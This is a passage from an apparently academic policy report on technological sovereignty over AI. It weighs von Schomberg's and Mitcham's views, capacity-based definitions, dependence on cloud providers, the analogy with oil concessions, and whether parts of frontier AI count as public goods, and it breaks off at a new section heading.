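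Recent European policy gives the prediction some support. The European Commission (2026) describes its approach to technological sovereignty as "grounded in openness, partnership and fair competition" in its proposed revision of the Chips Act, which it presented on June 3, 2026, according to CEIAS's *Chips Act 2.0 and Europe's semiconductor objectives* (2026). But governments disagree about what this allows. An analyst at the think tank Interface, quoted in Science|Business' *Industry and observers express concern that isolation could harm Europe's semiconductor industry*, said that some want rules on EU-only ownership and control that would effectively shut out the large American cloud companies. Others want European systems to keep working with American ones. If the first group prevailed, the EU would have the closure that von Schomberg fears, despite its stated commitment to openness.

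In their first counterargument, Mikhailovsky and Seredkina also dispute the link between sovereignty and closure. They argue that no one has proved that nation-states operate in closed conditions or require the same of their engineers, and that a government can develop technology for political ends without being nationalistic. This is logically correct, since a government might fund a malaria vaccine for political reasons and then publish the formula. But the lack of proof that states close themselves off is not evidence that they stay open. The national models that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina go on to defend also involve, by their own account, "a considerable level of state control", so they largely concede the charge of control even though they have an answer to the charge of closure.

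Von Schomberg defends openness without claiming that technology belongs to everyone. Neither his abstract nor the passages that his critics quote call technology a shared resource. Von Schomberg and Böschen use the term "knowledge commons" for science. They fear that large academic publishers, including Elsevier and Springer, are eroding this commons as they move from publishing into data analytics and gain more control over access to research. They discuss technology in terms of markets, partners and dependencies. They come closest to treating it as shared when they suggest that states could invest in international governance, develop capacities jointly and ensure "equitable access" to them. Even that would not change who owns the technology, since a company can sell its AI model in every country and still own it outright.

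### Limits without goals

According to Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, von Schomberg also objects that technological sovereignty belongs to an "ethics of moral constraint", meaning that it tells innovators what they should not do but offers no positive goal. The contrast goes back to his earlier work. *It takes two to tango* (2023), a paper on the politics of responsible innovation, credits him with a shift from an ethics of constraints to an "ethics of construction", which asks what we want innovation to do. However, that paper uses the contrast to explain what is new about responsible innovation, not to discuss sovereignty.

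This criticism of sovereignty is weak, because states often set positive goals for technology, as in the Apollo programme. It also fits badly with the abstract, in which von Schomberg credits technological sovereignty with giving technological capacities "directionality". Mikhailovsky and Seredkina's paraphrase may be too strong, or von Schomberg may mean only state control that guards a technology without deciding what it should achieve.

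A more modest version of the objection still holds: controlling a technology does not by itself give it a good direction. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, finds this mistake in European plans for AI, which seem to assume that AI made in Europe will automatically be responsible while also calling for relaxing the rules that protect European values. A European company can build an intrusive surveillance system as easily as an American or Chinese one can.

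### What the AI Act leaves out

Von Schomberg makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. In a passage that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote, he grants that the Act secures compliance with ethical standards, such as respect for individual autonomy. But he thinks it overlooks the danger of becoming dependent on AI systems whose workings remain opaque, often because property rights protect them. He also faults the Act for not defining which outcomes would be good for society.

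A hospital might rely on a diagnostic model that has passed every legal test, only for the supplier to double the price or replace the model with a new version. The hospital cannot examine what has changed, and its staff may be out of practice at doing the work themselves. A law about product risks may offer no remedy, because the product never failed. Advocates of technological sovereignty want to prevent this kind of one-sided dependence, and von Schomberg agrees with them, though his concern here is dependence on a private owner, who need not be foreign. Von Schomberg and Böschen make the same point about essential medicines, where the EU's lack of production capacity leaves it relying more on particular companies than on other states.

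Others share his view that managing risk is not enough. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), writing for the commentary site Project Syndicate, think the Act's risk rules will remain useful as the technology changes. But they argue that seeing the state only as a regulator misses the larger point that governments can influence the conditions in which innovation arises, and therefore its direction.

Some defenders of the Act think it already does more than set limits. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) calls well-designed regulation the foundation of innovation and compares AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals. It presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology's effects early on, and the technology is hard to change by the time they know enough. The Act's remedies include support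 for small companies, fundamental rights impact assessments, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. These measures may well produce better products. But a sandbox helps a company test what it has already decided to build, so von Schomberg's point about desirable outcomes still stands.

Whether a law like the AI Act should define such outcomes is a separate question. People who disagree about what makes a good life can often agree that some things are intolerable, so a prohibition is easier to justify than an official list of AI's proper purposes. Political pressure has in any case been to weaken the Act's limits, not to add goals. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* recounts that the Commission responded to complaints about the burden of regulation by proposing a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone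 the obligations for high-risk systems.

Von Schomberg turns to public investment, which is better suited to setting goals. He writes that responsible innovation has the ambition "not just to respect human agency but to enhance it through public investments". A government that pays for speech recognition in a minority language gives its speakers something they lacked without forbidding anyone to build anything else. If the contract lets public bodies inspect and keep the system, the investment also reduces their dependence on opaque products.

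But taxpayers have to pay whether they like the project or not, and someone has to choose between the minority language and, say, a model for cancer screening. *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) argues that mainstream research on innovation hides such questions, partly because this suits people with power and privilege. Von Schomberg's proposal makes the choice more visible but also gives the state a larger role in making it. As a critic of state control, he needs to explain how that role differs from the one he objects to.

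### Can deliberation change what has already been decided?

He would presumably explain that the state does not choose alone. Responsible innovation draws on deliberative democracy, in which decisions gain legitimacy because the people concerned have reasoned about them together. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina challenge this claim in their second counterargument. Citing the researcher Penttilä, they ask whether the public may help shape the framework of responsible innovation itself or may only join discussions whose terms others have fixed. If the public may only join such discussions, deliberation can become a tool for legitimising decisions that officials have already made, with the appearance of participation covering up real conflicts and inequalities.

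The working paper, published shortly after their article, contains some support for this suspicion. Von Schomberg and Böschen recommend participatory foresight, in which stakeholders imagine possible futures and work toward a preferable one. They write that these exercises are meant to commit participants to social objectives, such as those of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate and environmental programme, and are "not instruments for public participatory scrutiny". Someone who thinks the Green Deal burdens poor households too heavily could presumably discuss how to reach its objectives, but would have less opportunity to question the objectives themselves.

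This can be legitimate, since elected politicians may set a goal and invite others to help work out the means. But the goal then gets its legitimacy from the election, not from the foresight exercise. Von Schomberg and Böschen are aware of the danger, as their attack on "acceptance" shows, and they want a wider group of people to share in decisions about how research funding works. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina offer no better alternative. They report that society takes practically no part in decisions about science and technology in Russia, whose approach they defend. A government that does not consult its public has even less reason to claim public agreement than one that stages a sham consultation.

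Deliberation also has to end at some point. The philosophers Darya Bylieva and Alfred Nordmann, whom Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote, complain that responsible innovation treats different ideas of the good life "as if these notions could co-exist without contradiction". Sometimes they can, as when one school uses AI tutors and another does not. But if a company must either publish a model's weights or keep them secret, one side will lose. Sand thinks political philosophy should begin with urgent disagreements like this one, and mutual responsiveness gives the participants no rule for settling them.

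### Can market innovation be responsible?

A decade before this exchange, the philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens questioned whether innovation could be responsible while its purpose was economic. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina report two of their arguments. The first is that companies, campaign groups and public bodies want such different things that attempts to involve them all in innovation are liable to fail. The second is that responsible innovation keeps the ordinary economic meaning of "innovation", in which a new technology succeeds by finding a market and contributing to growth. But the pursuit of profit and growth has helped cause the environmental damage and inequality that responsible innovation is meant to address.

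*It takes two to tango* uses this criticism to distinguish "weak" from "strong" responsible innovation. The weak form keeps the market concept of innovation and adds ethical requirements to it. The paper describes how this can decline into box-ticking, comparable to greenwashing, in which researchers adopt the vocabulary to satisfy funders but carry on as before. The strong form would change the concept itself. In ancient Greece, innovation was a political concept that meant introducing change into the established order. The paper's model is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of action. Arendt separated action from labour, which keeps us alive, and from work, which produces lasting things. For her, to act is to begin something unexpected in public, among people who differ from one another.

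This helps explain why a project can meet every formal requirement and still give the public no more influence than before. It is less useful for deciding who should pay for an expensive data centre, or what should happen to a company that prefers the old concept of innovation because it is profitable.

Markets and responsibility conflict only in some cases. Cheaper solar panels, for example, benefit both their makers and the climate. But a company can earn more by doing what a fair discussion would reject, such as keeping its system opaque so that customers find it hard to leave. Von Schomberg accepts much of this. He and Böschen write that markets "consistently fall short" of delivering an environmentally responsible transition, and they call the promise of sustainable growth for all more an ideology than a practice.

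Yet von Schomberg also wants the economy to stay as open as possible, and this is where Blok and Lemmens's objection is hardest for him to avoid. In an open economy, a company that pays to act responsibly has to compete with foreign companies that do not. Public money can cover the difference, or a rule can impose the same cost on everyone who sells in the territory, including importers. Either solution requires a public authority that can tax or regulate.

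### Control and direction

Mitcham and von Schomberg seem further apart than they are because "technological sovereignty" can mean either control over a technology or a say in its direction. They disagree less about control than the titles of their work suggest, because Mitcham does not ask for state ownership. Von Schomberg's warning about closed economies therefore applies better to governments that pursue sovereignty through industrial policy than to the Mitcham lecture he was answering.

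Von Schomberg and Mitcham mostly agree about the direction of innovation. Mitcham's "juggernaut" is engineering that builds whatever sells, and von Schomberg makes much the same complaint about the market in policy terms. Both also think ethics is not enough. Von Schomberg wants something close to innovation sovereignty, which a political community can have without owning factories.

Mitcham, following Aristotle, relies on political power where moral argument fails to persuade people, whereas von Schomberg puts more trust in collaboration. But he and Böschen concede that projects such as Living Labs need "clear top-down support" from policy, regulation and strategic investment to have a wider effect. Mitcham and von Schomberg still disagree about how much a government can expect from dialogue before it has to use its powers.

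Research grants and deliberation may do little to steer frontier AI. A company that trains its models with private money has no grant to lose and can refuse to deliberate. To change what such a company builds, a government needs a law that binds it or something the company wants, such as public contracts, electricity or access to customers.

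## Is the state's claim a claim to control or only to capacity?

A government that cannot do without an AI company will struggle to enforce laws against it or threaten to cancel its contracts. Innovation-policy researchers have therefore developed a modest idea of technological sovereignty, which concerns whether a country can get the technologies it needs on acceptable terms more than who owns them.

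### Two definitions

*Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), a position paper from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, defines the term as the ability of a state or a federation of states to supply the technologies it considers "critical for its welfare, competitiveness, and ability to act". The state or federation must also be able to develop these technologies itself or obtain them from other economies "without one-sided structural dependency".

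Edler, Blind and colleagues (2021) argue in *Technology Sovereignty as an Emerging Frame for Innovation Policy* that the ability is a means, not an end. They locate sovereignty in what a government can do rather than in a territory or object it rules. They take from sociology the idea of embedded agency, that governments act deliberately but within limits set by institutions and economic ties. Other governments create some of those limits as part of a strategy.

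In *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky*, March and Schieferdecker (2021) define technological sovereignty as the ability of a polity, or political community, to "self-determinedly shape the development and use of technologies and technology-based innovations" that affect its political and economic sovereignty. This is broader than Fraunhofer's definition because "shape" includes a say in the direction of innovation. Edler and colleagues treat that as innovation sovereignty, which requires technology as well as production capacity, infrastructure and suitable rules.

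March and Schieferdecker treat sovereignty as what a state can in fact do, so it comes in degrees. They disagree with some legal scholars, who hold that a state is either sovereign or not. Their definition suits technology policy, but it makes sovereignty a measure of ability rather than legal standing. Two states with the same legal standing can differ greatly in ability, and the weaker one has no less right to govern itself.

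They also argue that technological sovereignty and international trade depend on each other. A country with its own engineers can check the quality of what it imports and adapt it to local use, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. In a 2007 study they cite, Liu and Buck found that Chinese firms with more research staff or infrastructure gained more from foreign technology. Trade in turn gives firms a larger market over which to spread their research costs, and some research facilities cost more than any one country can pay. Early studies found little evidence that trade strengthens technological ability, though newer ones find more. Most of this research concerns firms. It gives a country good reason to stay open to trade, but a country's firms can prosper from trade with a dominant supplier even when its government cannot refuse that supplier's demands.

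### When does a technology warrant protection?

Edler and colleagues propose four steps for deciding whether a government should worry about a particular technology:

1. Establish whether the technology is critical, meaning indispensable now or likely to become so, and whether an outside shock could cut off access to it.
2. Identify the function it serves, which may be a core task of the state such as defence, a need of society such as healthcare, or economic competitiveness. Knowing the function makes it possible to look for substitutes.
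3. Choose the territory within which supply has to be secure. For Germany they choose the EU, whose members share a market, common rules and a democratic model of government.
4. Compare what that territory can do for itself with what it has to obtain from others, and assess how safe the outside supply is.

Outside supply is safer when there are many suppliers, when their home countries are stable and keep to trade rules, and when those countries depend on the buyer in return. The analysis covers roughly six months to ten years. Better stockpiles can cover shorter interruptions, and a country can develop many new skills over longer periods.

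The steps can show that a popular worry is exaggerated. In 2020 the debate about 5G networks centred on Huawei, and Chinese companies did hold 33% of 5G patents. But European companies held 17%, and Nokia and Ericsson were among the world's leading makers of network equipment. Edler and colleagues concluded that there was in principle no one-sided dependence on China. The method's weakness is that a government applies it to itself. Officials who want to subsidise an industry have a motive to call its products critical, so the analysts need some independence from them.

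### Hospitals that run on foreign AI

In a hypothetical state of ten million people, hospitals use an American company's AI model to draft letters to patients and decide which scans a radiologist sees first. The hospitals also rent the computers that run the model from the same company.

These uses are not equally critical. If the model disappeared, doctors could go back to writing their own letters the next day. Losing the system that sorts scans could delay treatment for someone with a stroke, especially if the hospital had cut its night staff because the system worked so well. Fraunhofer's six-month threshold fits this case badly, since patients could die during a week's interruption and no one can stockpile a rented service. The closest substitute for a stockpile is an open-weight model that staff have already tested, on machines the hospitals control.

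Because the function is healthcare, the state has to protect timely diagnosis rather than this particular model. A rival model, older image-reading software or more radiologists could replace it, but computing power is harder to replace. In *Technological Sovereignty, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex*, Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic (2026) put Amazon's share of the European cloud market in 2025 at 30%, Microsoft's at 25% and Google's at 15%, with other American companies holding a further 12%.

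How concentrated this market is depends on whether one counts by company or by country. Edler and colleagues recommend the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. The three largest companies contribute 900 + 625 + 225 = 1,750, but if suppliers are grouped by country, the American share of 82% alone contributes 6,724. A hospital worried about prices can choose among several companies, but a government worried about an American export order has few suppliers to choose from outside the United States.

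The supplier would lose little revenue by withdrawing. Suppose the hospitals pay $100 million a year. Microsoft's revenue in 2025 was $282 billion, so a company of that size would lose less than 0.04% of its sales. Withdrawing suddenly would alarm its other public customers, so it is unlikely to do so for business reasons. But its home government could order it to leave, as the United States ordered Google to stop supplying Huawei. The state is safer if its own industry makes something that the United States needs.

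A domestic model would be expensive, and it would not help much if it still ran on rented American computers. A second supplier would cost far less and would protect the hospitals against a price rise or a bankruptcy, but it would protect them against an export order only if that supplier were in a different country from the first. The hospitals would also need records that both systems can read and staff who have practised switching.

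Neighbouring states could instead share a regional computing facility. Its chips would still come from abroad, but an export ban would stop only new deliveries, whereas a cloud company can switch off a service at once. For this state, the proportionate answer is probably a second supplier for everyday use and a tested open-weight model on shared regional machines for emergencies. A national model would be worth its cost only if no outside model worked safely in the local language, or if the state could trust no supplier or partner.

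### Whose capacity is it?

So far this report has treated the state as the one that chooses and acts, but companies own much of a country's technological capacity. The philosopher Luciano Floridi raised this problem early, in 2020, when he described digital sovereignty as a kind of control over digital processes and infrastructure and stressed that companies "design, produce, sell, and maintain" the technology. March and Schieferdecker, who quote this remark, add that companies can use their greater knowledge to set the rules in a new field before the state does. They conclude that governments need their own technical expertise.

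Crespi and colleagues conclude, more radically, that researchers should stop assuming the state is almost by definition the sovereign and should examine who exercises technological sovereignty in each case. In the United States, businesses' share of research and development funding rose from about 50% in the 1980s to nearly 80% in 2025. Information technology firms made up eight of the world's twenty largest corporate research spenders in 2003 and eleven in 2024, when they held the top seven places. Of the notable AI models released in 2025, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and only 2 from Europe.

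These figures show who pays for research and where models come from, but not who is in control. Chinese companies also do much of their country's AI development, yet the Chinese government can direct them, and its venture funds have put an estimated $912 billion into strategic industries related to AI. The evidence on lock-in is more relevant to control. Once an army has moved its classified data into a company's cloud, the company can raise the price or restrict access, and moving out is slow and costly. Crespi and colleagues also cite SpaceX's decision in 2022 to limit where its Starlink satellite service worked in Ukraine, which they take as proof that a private executive can alter a state's military operations.

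They sort the possibilities by how much capacity a country has and who leads its development. They do not mean the scheme as a strict classification, and China appears twice among their examples.

| Who leads | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The United States | Many EU members, in cloud computing and AI services |
| The state | China in part; European projects such as Airbus | Russia, outside its military, nuclear and space industries |
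| Both together | China, where companies compete under close state direction | A risk for EU programmes that subsidise private owners |

This challenge weakens a definition of sovereignty based on ability more than one based on authority. The United States has authority over Amazon because it can make Amazon obey the law. But Amazon has the ability to run a national cloud, and the government can use that ability only as long as a contract or an emergency law allows. So a state that claims only capacity still needs enough control to inspect a system it depends on, take its data elsewhere and keep an essential service running in a crisis.

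Srivastava and Bullock (2024) argue in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* that a state can work with companies without becoming less sovereign. They distinguish sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. The institution is reserved for states, so no company can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. The practice is the everyday work of governing, which states have long shared with contractors and charities. On this view of "hybrid sovereignty", a state's power can have private as well as public sources. States therefore seek sovereignty over AI and also through AI, as when the United States uses it to find fraudulent Medicare claims. The EU does both when it regulates American technology companies while working with them to build its "sovereign cloud".

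Whether such a partnership increases or reduces a state's power depends largely on whether the state could leave it. For example, a tax office has hired a contractor if it can move its records to another system within a few months. Otherwise it is what Crespi and colleagues call a tenant, and the provider can change the terms.

### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" with the foreign oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and said it was helping to build the nation. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, uses much the same language when it sells governments "AI factories". In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with elaborate formulas, which turned a political conflict over who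 should control the oil into a technical one about shares.

Producing countries later took ownership, but many still depended on foreign expertise. The oil companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular machines and kept engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India as part of its sovereign AI work there, and commercial use of its model-building software requires a licence costing at least $4,500 a year per processor. A large pool of developers gives a country less independence if they know only one company's tools.

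*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 agreement in the United Arab Emirates under which G42, a company aligned with the Emirati state, owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft has operational control. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much know-how such deals transfer. Aramco did something similar after its nationalisation, when it began to score suppliers on the training, research and wages they provided inside Saudi Arabia. For AI, a useful measure would be whether local engineers can modify a system and move it to another company's hardware.

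The comparison is limited, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, because oil companies came for something the host country already had, whereas AI companies bring something it lacks. When producing countries nationalised foreign oil companies, they relied on the principle, declared in a 1962 United Nations resolution, that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. A government cannot stretch that principle to cover a model trained abroad merely because its hospitals use the model. It has a better case for controlling the patient records those hospitals supply, and it could grant access to them only in return for local training or a share in the improved model.

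### Can any country have all of it?

Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, conclude that complete AI sovereignty is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". AI depends on a "stack" of layers, from minerals, energy and chips through networks, data centres and data to models and applications. A few companies or countries dominate several of these layers. For instance, China refines most of the critical minerals, and only one firm can supply the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. Even China, which they rank as a leader at every layer, is strong mainly in older generations of chips.

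Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to both institutions, and all four would benefit if governments kept buying from abroad. That is a reason to read the policy advice with care, but the facts about chips and minerals do not depend on who funds the institutions.

The finding rules out autarky, which neither Edler nor March and Schieferdecker defended, but it creates a subtler difficulty for them. Frontier models are trained mainly in the United States and China, so a smaller state that needs one may be unable to avoid one-sided dependence, even by Fraunhofer's undemanding standard. Buying from both countries would help, but it would expose the state to pressure from two governments. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, finds more suppliers where it can and insists on technical standards that make switching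 possible. They think most countries have the greatest freedom in applications, where they can adapt existing models to their own languages and laws.

In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, Belli and Bhinder reject the choice between autarky and openness. They define cooperative digital sovereignty as the capacity of a state and its society to "understand, develop, govern, and benefit from" AI and other digital systems. States use this capacity to pursue their own priorities and technological autonomy, partly through open-source software, interoperability and trusted cooperation. Countries that cannot afford a full set of facilities can link their computing centres, build regional clouds or share energy supplies across borders.

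This kind of cooperation does not require identical laws. Two countries could agree on one format for medical scans while each kept its own rule about when an AI system may make a diagnosis without a doctor. Belli and Bhinder admit that compatible systems still create pressure for similar rules. They also warn against "sovereignty washing", in which a company or government calls a product sovereign even though it gives no real control. They would check whether a project builds domestic skills, protects rights and competition, lets users switch, and keeps data secure. A "sovereign" cloud that only stores data in the country might neither build domestic skills nor let users switch.

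Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who work at the consultancy Accenture, put the same idea into a formula. Openness, O, runs from 0 for autarky to 1 for full participation in international networks. Its benefits are g ln(1 + kO), which rise quickly at first and then level off, and its risks are pO, which rise steadily. A planner gives weight α to sovereignty and 1 − α to the benefits of openness, and λ stands for the planner's fear of exposure. The best level of openness between the two extremes satisfies

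(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp.

Complete isolation is therefore best only if (1 − α)gk is no greater than λp, which means that the losses from even the first small step toward openness would be at least as large as the gains. A defender of autarky would have to show that this is the case. The condition depends on the shape of the curves Singh and Sengupta chose, and they do not estimate the values from data.

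Pooling also replaces dependence on a supplier with dependence on partners. A government that hosts a regional computing centre might put its own hospitals first, as governments did when they restricted medical exports during the pandemic. Partners would need to agree in advance how much computing time each may use in an emergency, and would ideally spread the machines over several countries. The European Union's courts and common institutions can enforce such an agreement, but a looser group of states would have to rely more on trust.

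### A right to build but not to exclude

The case for capacity rests on what governments owe their own people. Edler and colleagues also appeal to the principle that states should govern their internal affairs without outside interference. Together, these grounds support the view that a state may build capacity and has the power to set conditions at home. A government may pay for research, train public engineers and refuse to buy systems that its hospitals could not later stop using. It may also require companies that sell in its territory to submit to inspection.

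None of this obliges anyone abroad to supply a state with a model. A state could fairly complain of coercion if another used a sudden cut-off to dictate its policies, but that would not establish a general right to foreign technology. Belli and Bhinder derive digital sovereignty from the right of peoples to self-determination, but say they do not claim that international law recognises a distinct right to it.

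The need for capacity also does not justify keeping technology from others. If a country's hospitals can use an AI model to diagnose strokes in time, their patients are no worse off when hospitals across the border use it too. Other countries can make the same claim to capacity, so a state that deliberately made its neighbours dependent would deny them what it demands for itself. Edler and colleagues agree that policies for technology sovereignty should not aim to force other nations into dependency. A government may have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model from an enemy, but it would have to argue from self-defence, and that argument does not depend on whether its own supply is secure.

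Fraunhofer's position is not entirely consistent. It includes competitiveness among the purposes of technology sovereignty, but a competitive advantage, unlike good healthcare, means having something others lack. The 2020 paper also recommends influencing standards "to direct international markets towards our own technologies", which could make foreign buyers more dependent on European suppliers. Basing the entitlement on public needs alone would be more consistent. Governments could still pursue competitiveness as an ordinary aim of economic policy, within the rules of trade, but they could not cite it as a reason for other countries to go without.

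Claims to capacity are harder to reconcile when computing resources are scarce. Any number of hospitals can run copies of the same open-weight model, but an hour of computing time reserved by one hospital is unavailable to the others. When chips are short, two states with equally good claims to capacity can limit each other's access even if neither intends to exclude the other, so they need a rule for sharing the supply.

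## Can technology be treated as a resource shared by all humanity?

States can copy a trained AI model without using it up, whereas they have to divide scarce chips. This supports the view that AI should belong to everyone, and if it did, a state would need a very good reason to withhold it. People who call a technology a shared resource may mean at least four things, which differ over who owns it, who decides about it and who benefits.

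### Four kinds of sharing

Street lighting is a standard example of what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less light for others and it is hard to stop passers-by from benefiting. A city may own the lamps and decide where they stand, but even people who pay no tax there can use the light. The lighting would still be a public good if a private donor owned the lamps. The term describes how people can use something and doesn't settle who should own or control it.

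A commons is a resource whose users manage it by their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a fishery at Alanya in Turkey where the fishers drew lots for their starting places each season and then moved one place a day, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. The users of a commons make the decisions about it and keep most of the benefit, whoever formally owns it, and outsiders may have no right to use it.

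Under the common heritage of humankind, a principle of international law, humanity as a whole holds the rights to a resource, so no state may appropriate it. An international body decides who may exploit the resource, and part of the benefit goes to countries that took no part in the work.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that, by scientists' own norms, a discovery belongs to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Under this norm, researchers still choose what to study, and anyone who can understand the results may use them. No court enforces the norm, and Merton noted that it conflicts with treating technology as private property.

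Publishing a model's weights fits some of these ideas of a shared resource but not others. Anyone may use the weights, but the company that publishes them alone decides what to release and when, so users do not manage them as a commons. The company also has no duty to help people who cannot afford the computers to run the model, though a common heritage rule might impose one.

### Which parts of frontier AI are public goods?

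The economist's two tests give different results for different parts of frontier AI.

| Part of frontier AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Hardly, apart from patents |
| Model weights | No | Yes while they are secret, hardly once they are public |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Often, through secrecy, copyright or contract |
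| Protection from catastrophic accidents | No | No |

Published AI methods and protection from AI accidents are global public goods, but computing power is not. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built on it without reducing Google's ability to use it. Methods that a company keeps secret are not global public goods.

Economists call something a club good if its owner can exclude people even though one more user would take nothing from the rest, as with a film on a streaming service. An AI model's weights are close to a club good while the company that owns them keeps them secret, and close to a public good once it publishes them. Since the company's decision determines which category applies, it can't use the category to decide whether to publish.

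Running a large AI model requires expensive hardware, even when its weights are free. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A university without such chips can download the model but cannot run it at full size.

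Combining the tests in a single score can hide a lack of access. The index in *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) rates language models from 0 to 1 on how well they serve many users at once, how freely people can access them, and how they affect society overall, then averages the three ratings. A closed model rated 0.9, 0 and 0.9 would average 0.6, the same as a model rated 0.6 on all three. A government worried about losing access would therefore want to see the access rating separately.

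Neither test detects harm to the people whom training data describe. Patient records easily pass the first test, because a hospital can copy them for every AI company in the world and still have them. But patients may suffer if their records become public, so some data that pass the test should still not be shared.

Protection from accidents has the opposite problem, since everyone wants it but few have a reason to pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of twenty countries. Together they would gain $20 billion, but no country would gain enough to pay for it alone. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global public goods that depend on the best single effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, from those that depend on the weakest link, such as eradicating smallpox. Published methods are mostly the first type, because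 one breakthrough is enough for everyone. Protection from AI accidents is closer to the second. If s₁ to sₙ measure how careful each of n developers is, the world's protection is roughly min(s₁, …, sₙ), so extra care by the most careful developer does not make up for carelessness by the least careful. This formula overstates the danger from a careless developer whose model is too weak to do much damage, but it is a fair approximation for developers of frontier models. A state therefore cannot secure this protection just by governing its own companies well.

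### Why no AI system had a certificate

"Digital public good" is also a certification that the Digital Public Goods Alliance awards to open software, data, content and AI systems. The Alliance counted 259 digital public goods in November 2026. Applicants must meet nine requirements, including an open licence, relevance to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, privacy protection and a design that avoids harm.

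*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues at the United Nations University (2026), investigates why the Digital Public Goods Alliance had not formally recognised any AI system by the time of publication. A few applications were under tentative review, delayed by questions about open training data and proof of safety. Yet in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states had committed to developing open AI models that benefit society as a whole.

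The study combined a review of policies and academic work with interviews of 20 experts and a survey of 37. Survey respondents rated free access, meaning access without third-party interference, at 4.70 out of 5 and freedom from charges at 4.03. Those from countries less prepared for AI cared more about freedom from charges. Respondents who put more weight on open-source status tended to put less on public benefit, which Stinckwich and colleagues take as a sign that the two aims can conflict. This evidence is weak, because with 37 respondents a correlation has to reach about 0.32 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and comparing many pairs of answers will turn up a few that strong by luck.

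In interviews, some developers argued that a system is open only if outsiders get everything they need to rebuild it, including the training data or at least a full description of it. But training data often contain personal or copyrighted material. An advisory group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF recommended a yes-or-no test for released models, based on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Stinckwich and colleagues prefer to describe degrees of openness, using a framework that checks 17 components of a model. A yes-or-no test is simpler and harder to manipulate, but it could exclude a useful diagnostic model whose developers have good reason to keep patient records confidential.

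The lack of certified systems is therefore partly due to a standard written mainly for ordinary software, and does not prove that AI cannot serve the public. The study makes a better case that an open licence is not enough. A government interviewee pointed out that an AI system without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. Most medical datasets for AI come from a few rich settings, mainly in the United States and China, so diagnostic tools trained on them work less well in hospitals elsewhere, even when access is free.

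### Openness in science

Von Schomberg reached a similar conclusion about research in his 2024 paper on the norms of science. He argued that open science needs mutual responsiveness as well as sharing, so that researchers and others adjust what they do based on what they learn from one another. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Towards the Non-Mertonian Ethos of a Non-Mertonian Science*, agrees that open-access publishing alone makes science open in name only and might deepen disparities. A laboratory with a large computing cluster, for instance, can learn far more from a published dataset than one with a few laptops.

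The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli (2024), in *Responsive Research and Scientific Autonomy*, accepts this but thinks von Schomberg puts too little trust in scientists. He had argued that during the Covid-19 pandemic, data was shared because of institutions, not because researchers freely chose to share it. Leonelli replies that individual researchers often did choose to share, out of personal commitment. She adds that astronomers and meteorologists had been sharing data for generations, and that only specialists can turn a general rule about sharing into a method that works in their field. Both may be right about different stages, since an institution can require researchers to deposit data but cannot easily make the data intelligible without their help.

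Leonelli calls AI development "by definition an unequal space", where even professional academics are at a strong disadvantage against the richest companies. She recommends norms from the philosopher Helen Longino: anyone with relevant expertise may join a scientific debate, and participants must respond to criticism but still judge which contributions deserve more weight, partly to keep science from repeating existing inequalities of power. For an AI company, following these norms would mean letting outside researchers test a system and responding to their findings, which is more demanding than putting a file online. Fuchs, in *Intricacies in Steering the Direction of Science*, endorses von Schomberg's idea that society shares responsibility for the direction of science, but warns that steering it remains difficult in theory and in practice.

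Under the norm, scientists can reasonably complain about companies that build on published research and publish little in return. One expert interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues feared "a privatization of the knowledge" as research moves into private laboratories. It is less clear whether the norm covers finished products. A chemist who publishes a reaction, for example, does not have to give away the factory that uses it. Model weights are hard to classify because they are both a research result that other scientists would want to study and part of the machinery that produces the model's output.

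### What do people elsewhere have a claim to?

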